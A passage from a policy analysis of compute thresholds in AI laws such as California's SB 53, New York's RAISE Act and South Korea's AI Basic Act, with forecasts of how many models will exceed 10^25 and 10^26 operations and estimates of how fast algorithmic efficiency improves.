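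SB 1047 would have exempted cheap runs above 10^26 operations. Under the newer laws, a company that trains such a model is a frontier developer with the basic duties, and those duties will reach more and smaller companies if hardware prices keep falling. Without higher thresholds, the lower tier would eventually include many developers far behind the frontier, though the revenue test would keep the upper tier small.

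Revenue is also an imperfect measure of who can build the most powerful models. A start-up with $3 billion from investors and no revenue yet could train a model with 10^27 operations and face only the basic duties, while an established company with $600 million in revenue would face the full set for a model trained with a tenth as many operations. A test based on spending would treat the start-up more sensibly.

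### The case for regulating companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose such a test in their paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. They want the duties to depend on the company rather than on any one of its models. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to in the current one. They offer the amount only as an illustration and suggest that a law could count spending on compute alone.

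Part of their argument is that training compute has become a worse guide to ability, as Erben and colleagues also reported. Shortly before the veto, OpenAI had released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. The smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) makes the related point that governments could see who was advancing by tracking chips and energy when progress came mainly from larger training runs.

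Counting training compute raises awkward questions. Training runs often fail and restart from an earlier saved copy, so a law has to specify whether the lost compute counts. If models learn continuously while people use them, training might never end. A covered model might also discover a more efficient design, which its developer then uses to train a powerful model below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan think lawmakers could answer these questions, but expect states to answer them differently and developers to exploit the differences.

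They also describe risks that a list of models wouldn't reveal. A company might fail to protect an algorithmic secret that would let a hostile government build powerful models, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. Two models might be dangerous only in combination, such as a capable autonomous agent that lacks knowledge of pathogens and a weaker model that has it. A rule about the company could cover all of these risks without defining when a modified model becomes a new one. The company could regularly report any dangerous abilities it had found in its systems.

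Ball and Ramakrishnan considered using a model's dangerous properties as the trigger for regulation but rejected the idea, and their reasons help explain why rules about particular hazards end up covering whole frontier companies. Researchers disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them, and the properties may emerge during training, when they are hardest to assess. If a dangerous finding brought new legal duties, developers would also have a reason not to look for one. Ball and Ramakrishnan think regulation should help discover the dangers, so it has to begin before anyone can prove them. This is a strong argument for broad reporting duties but a weaker one for heavy restrictions, because uncertainty about whether a model is dangerous is also a reason to hesitate before imposing them.

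Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that a company could avoid a spending threshold by dividing its research among subsidiaries. They argue that courts and regulators already treat related companies as one in banking, labour and bankruptcy law, and that evasion would be obvious among the five to ten American firms at the frontier. They admit that a rule for large companies would not be enough if many smaller developers could build models that help with biological weapons, and that they have no very good answer to that problem. They expect the largest developers to need special oversight even then.

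Their trigger would cover the whole of any company that spends more than $1 billion, including its small models, its security and its unreleased research. The sample definition also applies a generality test to the company instead of to each model. The company's research must aim at models that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks, so a firm that spent $2 billion solely on designing proteins would probably be exempt.

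They also discuss a compromise in which the law would cover a developer's wider activities once the developer trained one model with more than 10^26 operations. The state laws have taken a step in this direction by adding a revenue test to the compute threshold, but most of their duties still concern the frontier models.

### South Korea's three conditions

South Korea came closer than the American states to adding a test of danger. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, along with a presidential decree that supplies much of the detail. Eichen, in *A Window into South Korea’s AI Basic Act*, explains that the safety duties for "high-performance AI" apply only if a model meets all of these conditions:

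- Its developer used at least 10^26 operations in total to train it.
- It represents state-of-the-art technology.
- It could have widespread and significant effects on life, safety or fundamental rights.

The requirement that a model be state of the art acts as a relative threshold, much like the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities. Developers of older and mid-range models could therefore stop being covered even if the compute threshold stayed the same, which can't happen under the American state laws.

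The condition about effects is broad in practice, since millions of people may rely on a leading general model for medical or financial advice, whether or not it could help anyone build a weapon. It could in theory exempt a large model that its developer had shown to be harmless. It also creates the incentive that worried Ball and Ramakrishnan, because a developer that doesn't look for serious effects can more easily maintain that there are none. Because a model must meet all the conditions, a small one isn't covered, however dangerous it is.

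Covered developers must identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life, update their assessments every quarter and report safety incidents to the science ministry within 24 hours. A company that substantially modifies another developer's model, for instance through fine-tuning that changes its risks, can take on these duties too. This test tracks risk more closely than the EU's one-third rule, which is based only on compute. Fines are small, at most 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the ministry will not impose any during a grace period of at least a year.

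Before the decree was final, ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) called the law's compute threshold blunt and argued for oversight based on performance. The added conditions address part of that criticism, because exceeding the compute threshold is not enough for a model to be covered. Their effect depends largely on how the ministry interprets them, and Eichen notes that the ministry's guidelines are not legally binding.

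When the law took effect, the government believed that no existing model met its criteria, according to a news report reposted in Slashdot's *South Korea Launches Landmark Laws To Regulate AI*. This seems to conflict with Crowell & Moring's statement a few months later that a handful of models exceeded 10^26 operations. Officials may have lacked reliable compute figures, or may have thought that the largest models failed one of the other conditions. The report dates from January 2026, so it is poor evidence about models released since. It does show that a government can adopt a frontier threshold that initially covers nobody.

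### Two models under each rule

Two invented models illustrate the difference between measuring size and measuring danger. A small developer with $20 million in revenue trains the first with 8 × 10^24 operations, for about $5.6 million. This model matches the leading models on most tests and is very good at cyberattacks. A company with $10 billion in revenue and a research budget of $5 billion trains the second with 5 × 10^26 operations, for about $350 million. The second model is also state of the art, but thorough testing finds that it gives no useful help with weapons or cyberattacks.

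| Rule | Small developer's dangerous model | Rich developer's harmless model |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Exempt: below 10^26 and $100 million | Safety plan and reasonable care |
| California SB 53 | Exempt: below 10^26 | Full duties |
| New York RAISE Act, as first signed | Exempt: even if distilled, its developer has spent too little | Full duties |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Exempt: below 10^26 | Full duties |
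| Illinois SB 315 | Exempt: below 10^26 | Full duties, with yearly audits from 2028 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Exempt: below 10^26 | Probably full duties, because its effects could be widespread |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger | Exempt: spending below $1 billion | The whole company is covered |

These rules all exempt the small developer's dangerous model and most likely cover the rich developer's harmless one. Only South Korea's conditions let the rich developer argue that its test results should matter. The EU could cover the small developer's model because it doesn't classify models by compute alone.

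The rules differ more on how they treat a developer that trains an unremarkable model with 2 × 10^26 operations in the early 2030s, when this might cost $14 million. SB 1047 would have exempted the developer because of the low cost, and South Korea would probably exempt it because the model would no longer be state of the art. California, New York and Illinois would impose the basic duties unless their legislatures had raised the threshold.

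### Federal bills and the states' thresholds

At least one federal bill, which Congress has not passed, uses the same number. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, defines an advanced AI system as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part in an Energy Department testing programme before deploying such a system. The bill would use compute to decide which systems the government tests for danger, much as Heim and Koessler recommend, but it would also bar developers that refuse from deploying their systems.

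The executive branch has considered a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body whose rules have the force of law under a government supervisor. In the version described in a Lawfare article, its rules would bind all frontier developers. The body could write different rules for different hazards, but it would still need a definition of frontier developer to determine membership. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from ARI, an advocacy group that wants binding federal rules, argues that no existing law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks.

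A federal law could also override the state laws. If it set no compute threshold of its own, it would remove the main mandatory thresholds left in the United States. If it adopted the 10^26 threshold and attached heavier duties, large training runs would face stricter rules than they do now, but dangerous models trained with less compute would remain exempt.

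## Forecasts of how many models a fixed line will cover

Two forecasts from the spring of 2025 estimate how many models will exceed the fixed lines at 10^25 and 10^26 operations, and in both the number rises quickly.

The same thing has already happened at a lower line, 10^23 operations. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a public database of AI models, found 11 models above that line in 2020 and 81 by 2024. Its *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) lists at least 324 by May 2025. Some of the increase after 2024 may come from more thorough searching.

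### From a compute budget to a number of models

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, start with the total compute available for AI, which grows 4.1-fold a year in their median case. They divide it between training and other uses, such as answering users' questions, and assign a share of the training compute to the largest run. They then spread the rest over models of different sizes, following the pattern in Epoch's data on notable models from 2017 to 2023, and count the models above each threshold.

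The compute budget limits how many models of each size developers can train:

number of models in a size group = (compute assigned to the group) / (average compute per model)

Suppose developers use 3 × 10^27 operations for training in one year, and a quarter of that goes to models that average 2.5 × 10^25 operations. That quarter is enough for 30 models, all above the EU line if none is much smaller than the average. If total training compute grows 4.1-fold the next year and is divided in the same proportions, the group still has 30 models, but they average just over 10^26 operations, so many of them also pass the American line.

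Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models trained with more than 10^25 operations and 81 with more than 10^26. The 90% intervals are 103 to 306 and 45 to 148, respectively. They also expect the number of new models above each threshold to rise every year.

Going by the two medians, a single increase in the threshold would achieve little. Erben and colleagues recommended that the EU raise its threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, and the European Commission says the threshold is under review. On Kumar and Manning's figures, the higher threshold would still cover about half as many models by the end of 2028 as the current one would.

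### A line that moves with the largest run

Kumar and Manning also consider a relative line, which covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run to date. It would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year between 2025 and 2028, with no steep rise.

A simplified example shows why the two kinds of line behave differently. In it, developers release 30 models every year. Two use as much compute as the largest run, four use a quarter as much, eight use a sixteenth and sixteen use a sixty-fourth. The largest run takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations in year 1 and grows fourfold a year.

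| Year | Largest run (FLOP) | New models above a fixed 10^26 | Total above 10^26 | New models within a factor of ten of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 4.8 × 10^26 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| 3 | 1.9 × 10^27 | 14 | 22 | 6 |
| 4 | 7.7 × 10^27 | 30 | 52 | 6 |

In this example, the number of releases and the mix of relative sizes stay constant. The fixed line covers more models each year only because every size grows and smaller models are more common than large ones. By year 4 it covers every new model, including those trained with a sixty-fourth of the largest model's compute. The relative line covers the same six positions in the ranking each year.

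The fixed and relative lines both cover the largest training runs every year. The relative line exempts only developers further behind, even if their models are as dangerous as earlier models it covered.

The relative line's count is also less predictable than Kumar and Manning's narrow range suggests. Epoch uses almost the same definition, models with more than 10% of the compute of the largest run so far, and finds a historical median of three a year. In its main scenario, this number grows by 11% a year and reaches 11 in 2030. That implies six or seven models in 2025, about half of Kumar and Manning's figure. Epoch's other scenarios for 2030 range from three models, if only one or two developers keep paying for the largest runs, to 56, if investment spreads widely. A relative line removes the effect of growth in compute, but the number of models it covers still depends on how close competitors'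 training compute is to the leader's.

### Epoch's projection

Epoch starts with the largest training run and works down to smaller ones. It estimates the largest run's compute from the cost of the computing cluster, the number of operations per dollar of hardware, and the length of the run. In the median scenario, the cluster's cost rises about threefold a year, from about $3 billion at the start of 2025 to $200 billion by 2030. With better hardware and longer runs, the compute used in the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year.

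Epoch then estimates how many notable models developers will publish in total, extrapolating growth of 18% a year to reach 162 models in 2030. It draws their sizes from the spread of model sizes between 2010 and 2024, which it adjusts to fit the expected number of models near the frontier. Its median count of models above 10^26 operations is 10 by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030. The count by 2030 is 61 in the conservative scenario and 528 in the aggressive one.

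Epoch's median reaches 80 models about a year before Kumar and Manning's does, if "by 2028" means the start of the year, as Epoch's wording for 2027 and 2030 suggests. The two studies use the same database, so the gap comes mostly from their assumptions. Epoch assumes that the largest training run grows a little faster than total compute does in Kumar and Manning's forecast, and that the number of models rises every year. Kumar and Manning instead let the compute budget determine how many models developers can train.

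After making its forecast, Epoch added up the compute of all the models it expected and found that they would need too much electricity in 2030, so it cut its assumed cost for the largest cluster from roughly $300 billion to $200 billion. Even with this change, training would need about 50 gigawatts, around half of the power that Epoch expects AI data centres to have worldwide. The aggressive scenario would need 700 gigawatts, which Epoch calls plausible but unlikely.

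The spread of model sizes is a weak point in both forecasts. Epoch found no clear trend in the spread, but it varies so much from year to year that using the 2010 pattern instead of the 2017 one can change the predicted count by a factor of two. In Epoch's projection, a run of 10^26 operations would be about average by 2030, so the count depends mainly on how many ordinary models developers publish and less on the cost of the largest run.

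Both studies tested their methods against past years. This test is easy for Kumar and Manning's method because the spread of sizes they use comes from 2017 to 2023. Epoch's test was harder because it fitted its method only to data up to a cutoff and then predicted the number of new models in 2024. Across four high thresholds, its predictions were wrong by an average of five models with data up to 2022, and by 8.5 with data up to 2019, before GPT-3. Errors of that size matter much more to a forecast of 10 models than to one of 235. Epoch also simplified the test by extrapolating training compute directly instead of deriving it from investment, so the test does little to check the investment figures.

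### What the counts show so far

In October 2024, Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* listed no model that Epoch believed was trained with more than 10^26 operations. Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model in the database above that line, at an estimated 4.6 × 10^26.

The most detailed public count is Epoch AI's list of 33 models that it estimates or judges were trained with more than 10^25 operations. The list's entries stop in mid-2025. Another 22 models are probably below the line, but Epoch cannot rule out that they exceed it. Only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 have estimates above 10^26, and Epoch thinks Claude Opus 4 could have used as little as 5 × 10^25.

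A later Epoch AI table adds Grok 4 at 5 × 10^26, GPT-5 at 6.6 × 10^25 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max at 1.5 × 10^25, all from the second half of 2025. That makes at least 36 models above the EU line and three above the American one. But the table has no compute estimates for most of the leading closed models of 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, because their developers no longer publish enough information. Some or all of these may be above 10^26.

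These counts fit the forecast for the EU line reasonably well. Developers would have to add about 38 models a year to go from 33 in mid-2025 to the 165 that Kumar and Manning forecast for the end of 2028. They were already adding about two a month in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. The projections that Erben and colleagues cite, in which hundreds of models pass 10^25 by 2026, look too high for notable models.

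The evidence for the 10^26 line is much thinner. Epoch AI's median forecast was 10 models by 2026, and its published estimates include three above the line. The other seven might not exist, or they might be closed models whose compute is secret. In July 2026, Epoch still named Grok 4 as the largest known run. If the compute of the largest run had grown 4.6-fold a year after Grok 3, it would have reached about 4 × 10^27 operations by then, eight times Grok 4's total. Some leading models have also used less compute than their predecessors, which doesn't fit a steady trend.

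Chip sales give another check, and they don't depend on what developers disclose. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Kumar and Manning's median growth in total compute is 4.1-fold. If the slower rate held for four years, developers would end up with about a seventh of the compute in the median forecast:

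(4.1 / 2.5)^4 ≈ 7.2

Slower growth would probably still leave more than 80 models above the EU line of 10^25 in 2028. If every run that year were seven times smaller, the EU line would cover about as many of them as a line at 7 × 10^25 does in the original forecast, and even raising the line to 10^26 only halves Kumar and Manning's count. This estimate assumes that training keeps the same share of total compute and that the spread of model sizes doesn't change. The count above 10^26 is more sensitive to slower growth, because the largest runs passed that line only recently.

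### Models and the companies that train them

A rise from 33 models to 165 would not necessarily bring many new companies under the law. The 33 models on Epoch's list come from 12 developers, and OpenAI (eight), Google (six) and Anthropic (five) account for more than half. If the average number of models per developer stayed the same, 165 models would come from about 60 developers, but if the same 12 companies trained them all, they would average about 14 each.

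The workload for regulators and companies depends on how many developers are covered, as well as how many models. A safety framework under California's law covers a whole company, which can reuse most of it for its next model. Evaluations and incident reports under the EU AI Act concern particular models, so more models give a regulator more to read even if they come from the same companies. Neither forecast estimates the number of developers, which Epoch recommends as a next step.

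An early prediction was about companies as well as models. In March 2024 Jack Clark, in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, worked out what it would cost to reach each line. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which both lines were likely to affect. He assumed that an Nvidia H100 chip performs 2 × 10^15 operations per second at peak, that a training run achieves 40% of this, and that renting the chip costs $2 an hour:

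operations per chip-hour = 2 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3,600 = 2.88 × 10^18

chip-hours for 10^26 operations = 10^26 / (2.88 × 10^18) ≈ 34.7 million

The rent comes to about $69 million. Clark added 50% for software bugs and hardware failures, which gave $104 million for the American threshold and a tenth of that for the EU threshold. With the older A100 chips, he put the cost of 10^26 operations at $119 million before allowing for bugs and failures.

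Clark thought that very few companies had spent $100 million on a single training run but that many had spent more than $10 million, including European companies such as Mistral. He predicted that the EU would have to regulate "far more companies/AI systems than it anticipated".

Clark seems to have been right about AI systems. Erben and colleagues think a threshold should identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and Epoch's list had passed that number by mid-2025. Epoch also agrees with Clark's guess about Mistral Large. It estimates that training the model took 1.1 × 10^25 operations, but it based this estimate on the cost of training, and the figure is only slightly above the 10^25 threshold. The evidence that Clark was right about companies is weaker. Mistral is the only EU developer among the 12, and the AI Act doesn't state how many companies its drafters expected to cover.

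He could still be right if hardware gets cheaper. If prices keep falling at their past rate, his estimate of $10.4 million for 10^25 operations would drop to about $2.2 million by the end of 2028. Many more companies could afford that, but they may not want to train a new model when adapting an existing open-weight one costs much less.

### Why the forecasts are not counts of regulated models

A forecast of how many models will exceed a compute line can be higher or lower than the number a law covers. Epoch counts only notable models that are publicly known, so it leaves out internal models and many models well below the frontier. The proposed Commerce rule would have covered internal models, but the EU AI Act may not. Of the 324 models that Epoch thought were above 10^23 operations in 2025, 156 were notable, and only 84 of those had compute estimates. As the frontier moves further beyond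 10^25 and 10^26 operations, more of the models above those lines will be unremarkable, so a forecast of notable models will miss more of them.

Epoch AI has also changed its criteria for notable models, so new counts from its database are not directly comparable with the 2025 forecasts. In 2025 a model with 1,000 citations could count as notable, but by June 2026 it needed more than 5,000 to qualify by citations. A model can instead qualify by cost, which must now be at least $1 million or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater. If a developer spent $1 billion on one model, a $7 million run above 10^25 operations would no longer qualify by cost.

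Lawyers and database editors also disagree about what counts as one model. Epoch's forecast counts new training runs, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 count as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3. Under the European Commission's one-third rule, a modified version can count as a new model if another company adds enough compute. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (August 2026) considers whether OpenAI owes separate training-data summaries for two recent, related models, Luna and Sol. If Luna is the base model for Sol, one summary might in theory be enough, but the lab intends to treat such models as separate in future because both pose systemic risks. A regulator that did the same would count more models than Epoch does.

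Epoch's list can overstate how many models the EU AI Act covers, because the list is worldwide. It includes models from Aramco, the Saudi oil company, and from Chinese developers such as Huawei and ByteDance. The Act doesn't cover any of these that never reach the EU market.

The number of models covered by the American export control, the AI Diffusion Framework, would have differed even more from a simple count. Kumar and Manning caution that the framework's terms affect how to read their figures for later years. It exempted open-weight models and closed models that were no better than open-weight ones, so the 81 models in their median forecast could have included many that never needed a licence.

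Even with a perfect legal definition, a model's training compute would be uncertain. Epoch AI considers its "confident" estimates accurate to within a factor of three, its "likely" ones to within ten and its "speculative" ones to within thirty. When developers disclose too little, Epoch may infer compute from benchmark scores. In a test on models whose compute Epoch knew, these inferred estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method gave 1.5 × 10^25 operations for Qwen-2.5 72B instead of 7.9 × 10^24, which would have wrongly put the model above the EU's threshold of 10^25. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026, has a "likely" estimate of 9.7 × 10^24, just 3% below the threshold. Its true total, which only DeepSeek can tell the Commission, could be anywhere from a tenth of the threshold to almost ten times as much.

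## Measurements of how fast the compute needed for a given ability falls

The forecasts in the previous section count models by training compute, regardless of what the models can do. But better algorithms and data let developers reach the same ability with less compute each year, so a fixed threshold gradually stops matching the level of ability and danger its drafters had in mind. Estimates of how fast the required compute falls range from less than twofold to 60-fold a year.

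### The arithmetic of a falling requirement

Suppose that an ability, such as a certain score on a test, takes C0 operations of training compute today, and that the amount needed falls by a factor of a each year. After t years it takes:

C(t) = C0 / a^t

The amount has fallen tenfold when a^t = 10. Taking logarithms of both sides gives the time this takes:

t = ln 10 / ln a

| Yearly rate (a) | Time for a tenfold fall | Needed after three years, if 10^25 at first | Needed after three years, if 10^26 at first |
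|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.3 years | 1.3 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 2.1 years | 3.7 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 6 | 1.3 years | 4.6 × 10^22 | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| 10 | 1.0 year | 1.0 × 10^22 | 1.0 × 10^23 |
| 16 | 0.8 years | 2.4 × 10^21 | 2.4 × 10^22 |
| 60 | 0.6 years | 4.6 × 10^19 | 4.6 × 10^20 |

The highest rate, 60-fold a year, might describe progress on some tests for a few months, but it can hardly last for years. After three years at that rate, a single A100 chip running at peak speed could take less than two days to train a model with an ability that originally took 10^25 operations.

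### The threefold estimate

The first measurements were of image recognition. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an influential model from 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) showed how much these results depend on the target score. An easy target makes progress look slow, because early models can reach it by using more compute. Choosing a harder target could change the earlier estimates by a factor of about ten.

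The most widely cited estimate for language models comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which used a statistical model to relate performance to a model's size, training data and release date. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the data covered 231 models from 2012 to 2023, and the pre-training compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months. This means the compute needed fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year, usually rounded to three. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time is 4.5 to 14.3 months, which gives a yearly factor between 1.8 and 6.3.

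Later documents often repeat this result, which can make the evidence look stronger than it is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study for its range of two to six. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also takes its threefold figure from the 2024 estimate.

Prices offer a more independent check. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites a study of the cost of running open-weight models that reach a fixed score on a test of difficult science questions. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, the study found that the cost fell 3.2-fold a year (90% interval 1.5 to 6.8). This is the cost of using models rather than training them, but the rate is similar. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about fourfold in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

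The 2024 estimate has a serious weakness, which one of its authors describes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The estimate assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. If the developers with the most compute also had the best methods, the estimate could attribute gains to the wrong cause. Parker Whitfill raised this objection and argued that the true growth rate might be as low as one-ninth of the estimate. The estimate also covers only pre-training, so it leaves out gains from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

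### One scale for many tests

Models soon get nearly full marks on any single test, which makes it hard to follow progress over many years. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of ability. They then assumed that, for models built in the same way, the ability score S rises with the logarithm of training compute F:

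S = k ln F + b

Here k is the gain in ability from using more compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer can reach the same S with less compute, and the yearly rate is:

a = exp(Δb / k)

To estimate k, Ho and colleagues needed families of models that a developer had trained in different sizes with the same methods and data. They had enough information on only three, Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models:

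a = exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

A small error in k changes this result a lot. Using Llama 2 alone gives a rate of 4, while using Llama 3.1 alone gives 20. The full range is from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to exclude it. The sixfold estimate is higher than the threefold one, but the range is wide enough that the two are compatible.

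### How quickly others catch up

Aaron Scher took a simpler approach in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies catastrophic risks from AI. He wanted to know how soon developers could match an existing model with less compute, whatever means they used. He chose a series of score levels on an index that averages ten tests. For each level, he identified the models that had reached it with less compute than any model before them, and fitted a line through them.

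The median rate across the levels was 16-fold a year. Scher's subjectively weighted mean was 57-fold, which he rounds to 60. These rates are for models from 2023 to 2025 and include gains from post-training.

The results for individual levels range from twofold to about 30,000-fold a year. The highest figure is for a level that xAI's Grok 3 reached first, in February 2025. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with much less compute, according to outside estimates. Methods can't have improved that much in a week, so Grok 3 had probably used more compute than it needed. A commenter argued that the overall rate was high because of Grok 3 and another unusually large model, Llama 3.1 405B. When Scher recalculated without them, the mean fell to 44 but the median stayed at 16, which makes the median more believable.

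Scher also compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and performed better, although its training took about a tenth of the compute. That corresponds to a roughly 40-fold fall per year in the training compute needed. But the newer model reasons at length before answering, so using it takes more compute, which offsets part of the saving in training. Newer models may also do better because their developers trained them with these tests in mind.

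Scher and the commenter disagreed more about the method than about the likely result. Scher expected the compute needed for a given ability to fall 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. The commenter, when pressed for a forecast, expected the compute needed for one score to fall about 13-fold in a year.

The estimates differ partly because catching up is easier than leading. A developer that is catching up can train a smaller model by distillation or on data from an existing model, and it knows that the goal is achievable. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of an earlier language model's performance with about 3% of the training compute. Distillation reduces the compute needed for known abilities, but it doesn't by itself let the largest training runs reach new ones.

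Ho and colleagues tried to leave distilled models out of their main estimate to isolate the effect of a model's own training. Scher included them. His choice seems right for a regulator who wants to know when a known dangerous ability will need little compute, since developers will use whatever help existing models can give them. The lower estimates are more relevant to forecasting what the largest runs will be able to do.

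Epoch AI's best guess is that the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. This includes gains from post-training, although there is too little public data to measure those reliably. Better data may explain more of the progress than better algorithms. At tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would need to be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which OpenAI released almost six years earlier. Epoch AI finds it hard to attribute so large a gain to changes in design, and thinks a good part of it comes from cleaner and more carefully selected training data, much of it written by other models.

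### Whether small training runs benefit as much

The formula at the start of this section assumes that better methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale. If they mainly help large runs, a small developer will catch up more slowly than the formula predicts, and regulators will have less reason to lower a threshold.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small language models with and without the main innovations of the previous decade. Most of the innovations saved less than half the compute, and all of them together saved less than 90%, which is a gain of less than tenfold. The 2024 estimate implies a 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023.

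The transformer was the exception. It had replaced an older design called the LSTM, which reads text one piece at a time. For a modest level of performance, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer, but for a more demanding level it needed 29 times as much. The advantage grew with scale. Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, a typical amount for notable models in 2023, and combined it with their other results:

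352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

The transformer accounts for a factor of 352, a better division of compute between model size and training data for a factor of 3.7, and changes that help equally at every scale for a factor of 2.6. Together, these gains average about 2.1-fold a year over 11 years. A developer who used only 10^16 operations throughout might have gained just 20-fold, or about 1.3-fold a year, which is no faster than hardware improved.

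If gains depend this much on scale, developers may need ever larger runs to benefit from them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates the idea with a deliberately extreme formula:

ability = min(A, T) × T

A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute, both in arbitrary units. With A = 4 and T = 100, ability is 400. If A rises to 10, a developer can reach 400 with T = 40. If A rises to 20, T = 20 is enough, which is a fifth of the original compute. Raising A beyond 20 doesn't reduce the compute needed for that ability any further, because a run with T = 20 is too small to benefit from the better algorithms.

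The experiments of Gundlach and colleagues are weak evidence about runs near the legal thresholds. Their models had at most 29 million parameters, and they extrapolated over about five orders of magnitude to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, which is still almost 800 times below the EU threshold. They did not test better data, and they left out post-training and everything developed after 2023. Their result might also reflect what researchers chose to work on. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that the field may have found methods suited to large runs because it was making runs larger. If a law gave developers a strong reason to keep runs small, they might find more methods that work well at that size.

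Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They analysed how 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 scored on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, and separated the effects of compute, release date and developer. Methods shared across the industry cut the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold between the first and last parts of this period, or roughly 3.5-fold a year.

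Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to training compute, which grew about 5,000-fold among the top models. Below the frontier, better methods mattered much more. Among major developers, the least compute needed for a low score of 15% fell 50-fold in at most just over two years, or at least sixfold a year. With small developers included, it fell almost 8,000-fold.

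The two studies share an author, Neil Thompson of MIT, and conflict less than they appear to. Gundlach and colleagues compare designs and training recipes, while Mertens and colleagues also capture the effects of better data and of learning from larger models, which help small developers in particular. Their statistical model also assumes that shared progress saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, so it can't be used to test whether large runs gain more. Small runs probably gain less than large ones from new designs but a lot from learning from larger models. If so, the compute needed for known abilities will keep falling as long as small developers can learn from larger models.

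Mertens and colleagues also found that, among models from the same developer at any one time, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as effectively as those at the 10th. At the threefold annual rate, that gap equals more than three years of progress. A regulator who knew the average rate exactly would still often misjudge particular models near the threshold.

### Wider access and a moving frontier

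Suppose that each year hardware gives 1.4 times as much compute per dollar and better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third. The cost of that ability then falls by a factor of 4.2 a year. If a run costs $70 million at first, another developer can match it three years later for a little under $1 million, which Pilz, Heim and Brown call the access effect. If the original developer spends another $70 million at that point, it gets as much ability as about $5.2 billion would have bought at the start, which they call the performance effect.

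Leading developers have also been spending more. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies yearly growth of 1.5-fold from better hardware, 2.5-fold from larger investments and threefold from better algorithms, and rounds the result down to a tenfold yearly increase in effective compute. At that rate, the leaders would have a thousand times as much effective compute after three years, while far more people would be able to match the leaders' earlier abilities.

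*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests using the leaders' head start to study new abilities and build defences before those abilities spread. The length of the head start depends on *a*, the factor by which methods improve each year. If hardware improves 1.4-fold a year, a developer with a hundredth of the leader's original budget could match the original model after about 3.2 years when *a* is 3, but after only 1.5 years when *a* is 16. Developers with smaller budgets might therefore be able to train a model that helps novices make biological weapons before governments have finished setting up a screening system for synthetic DNA.

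### Lowering the line or raising it

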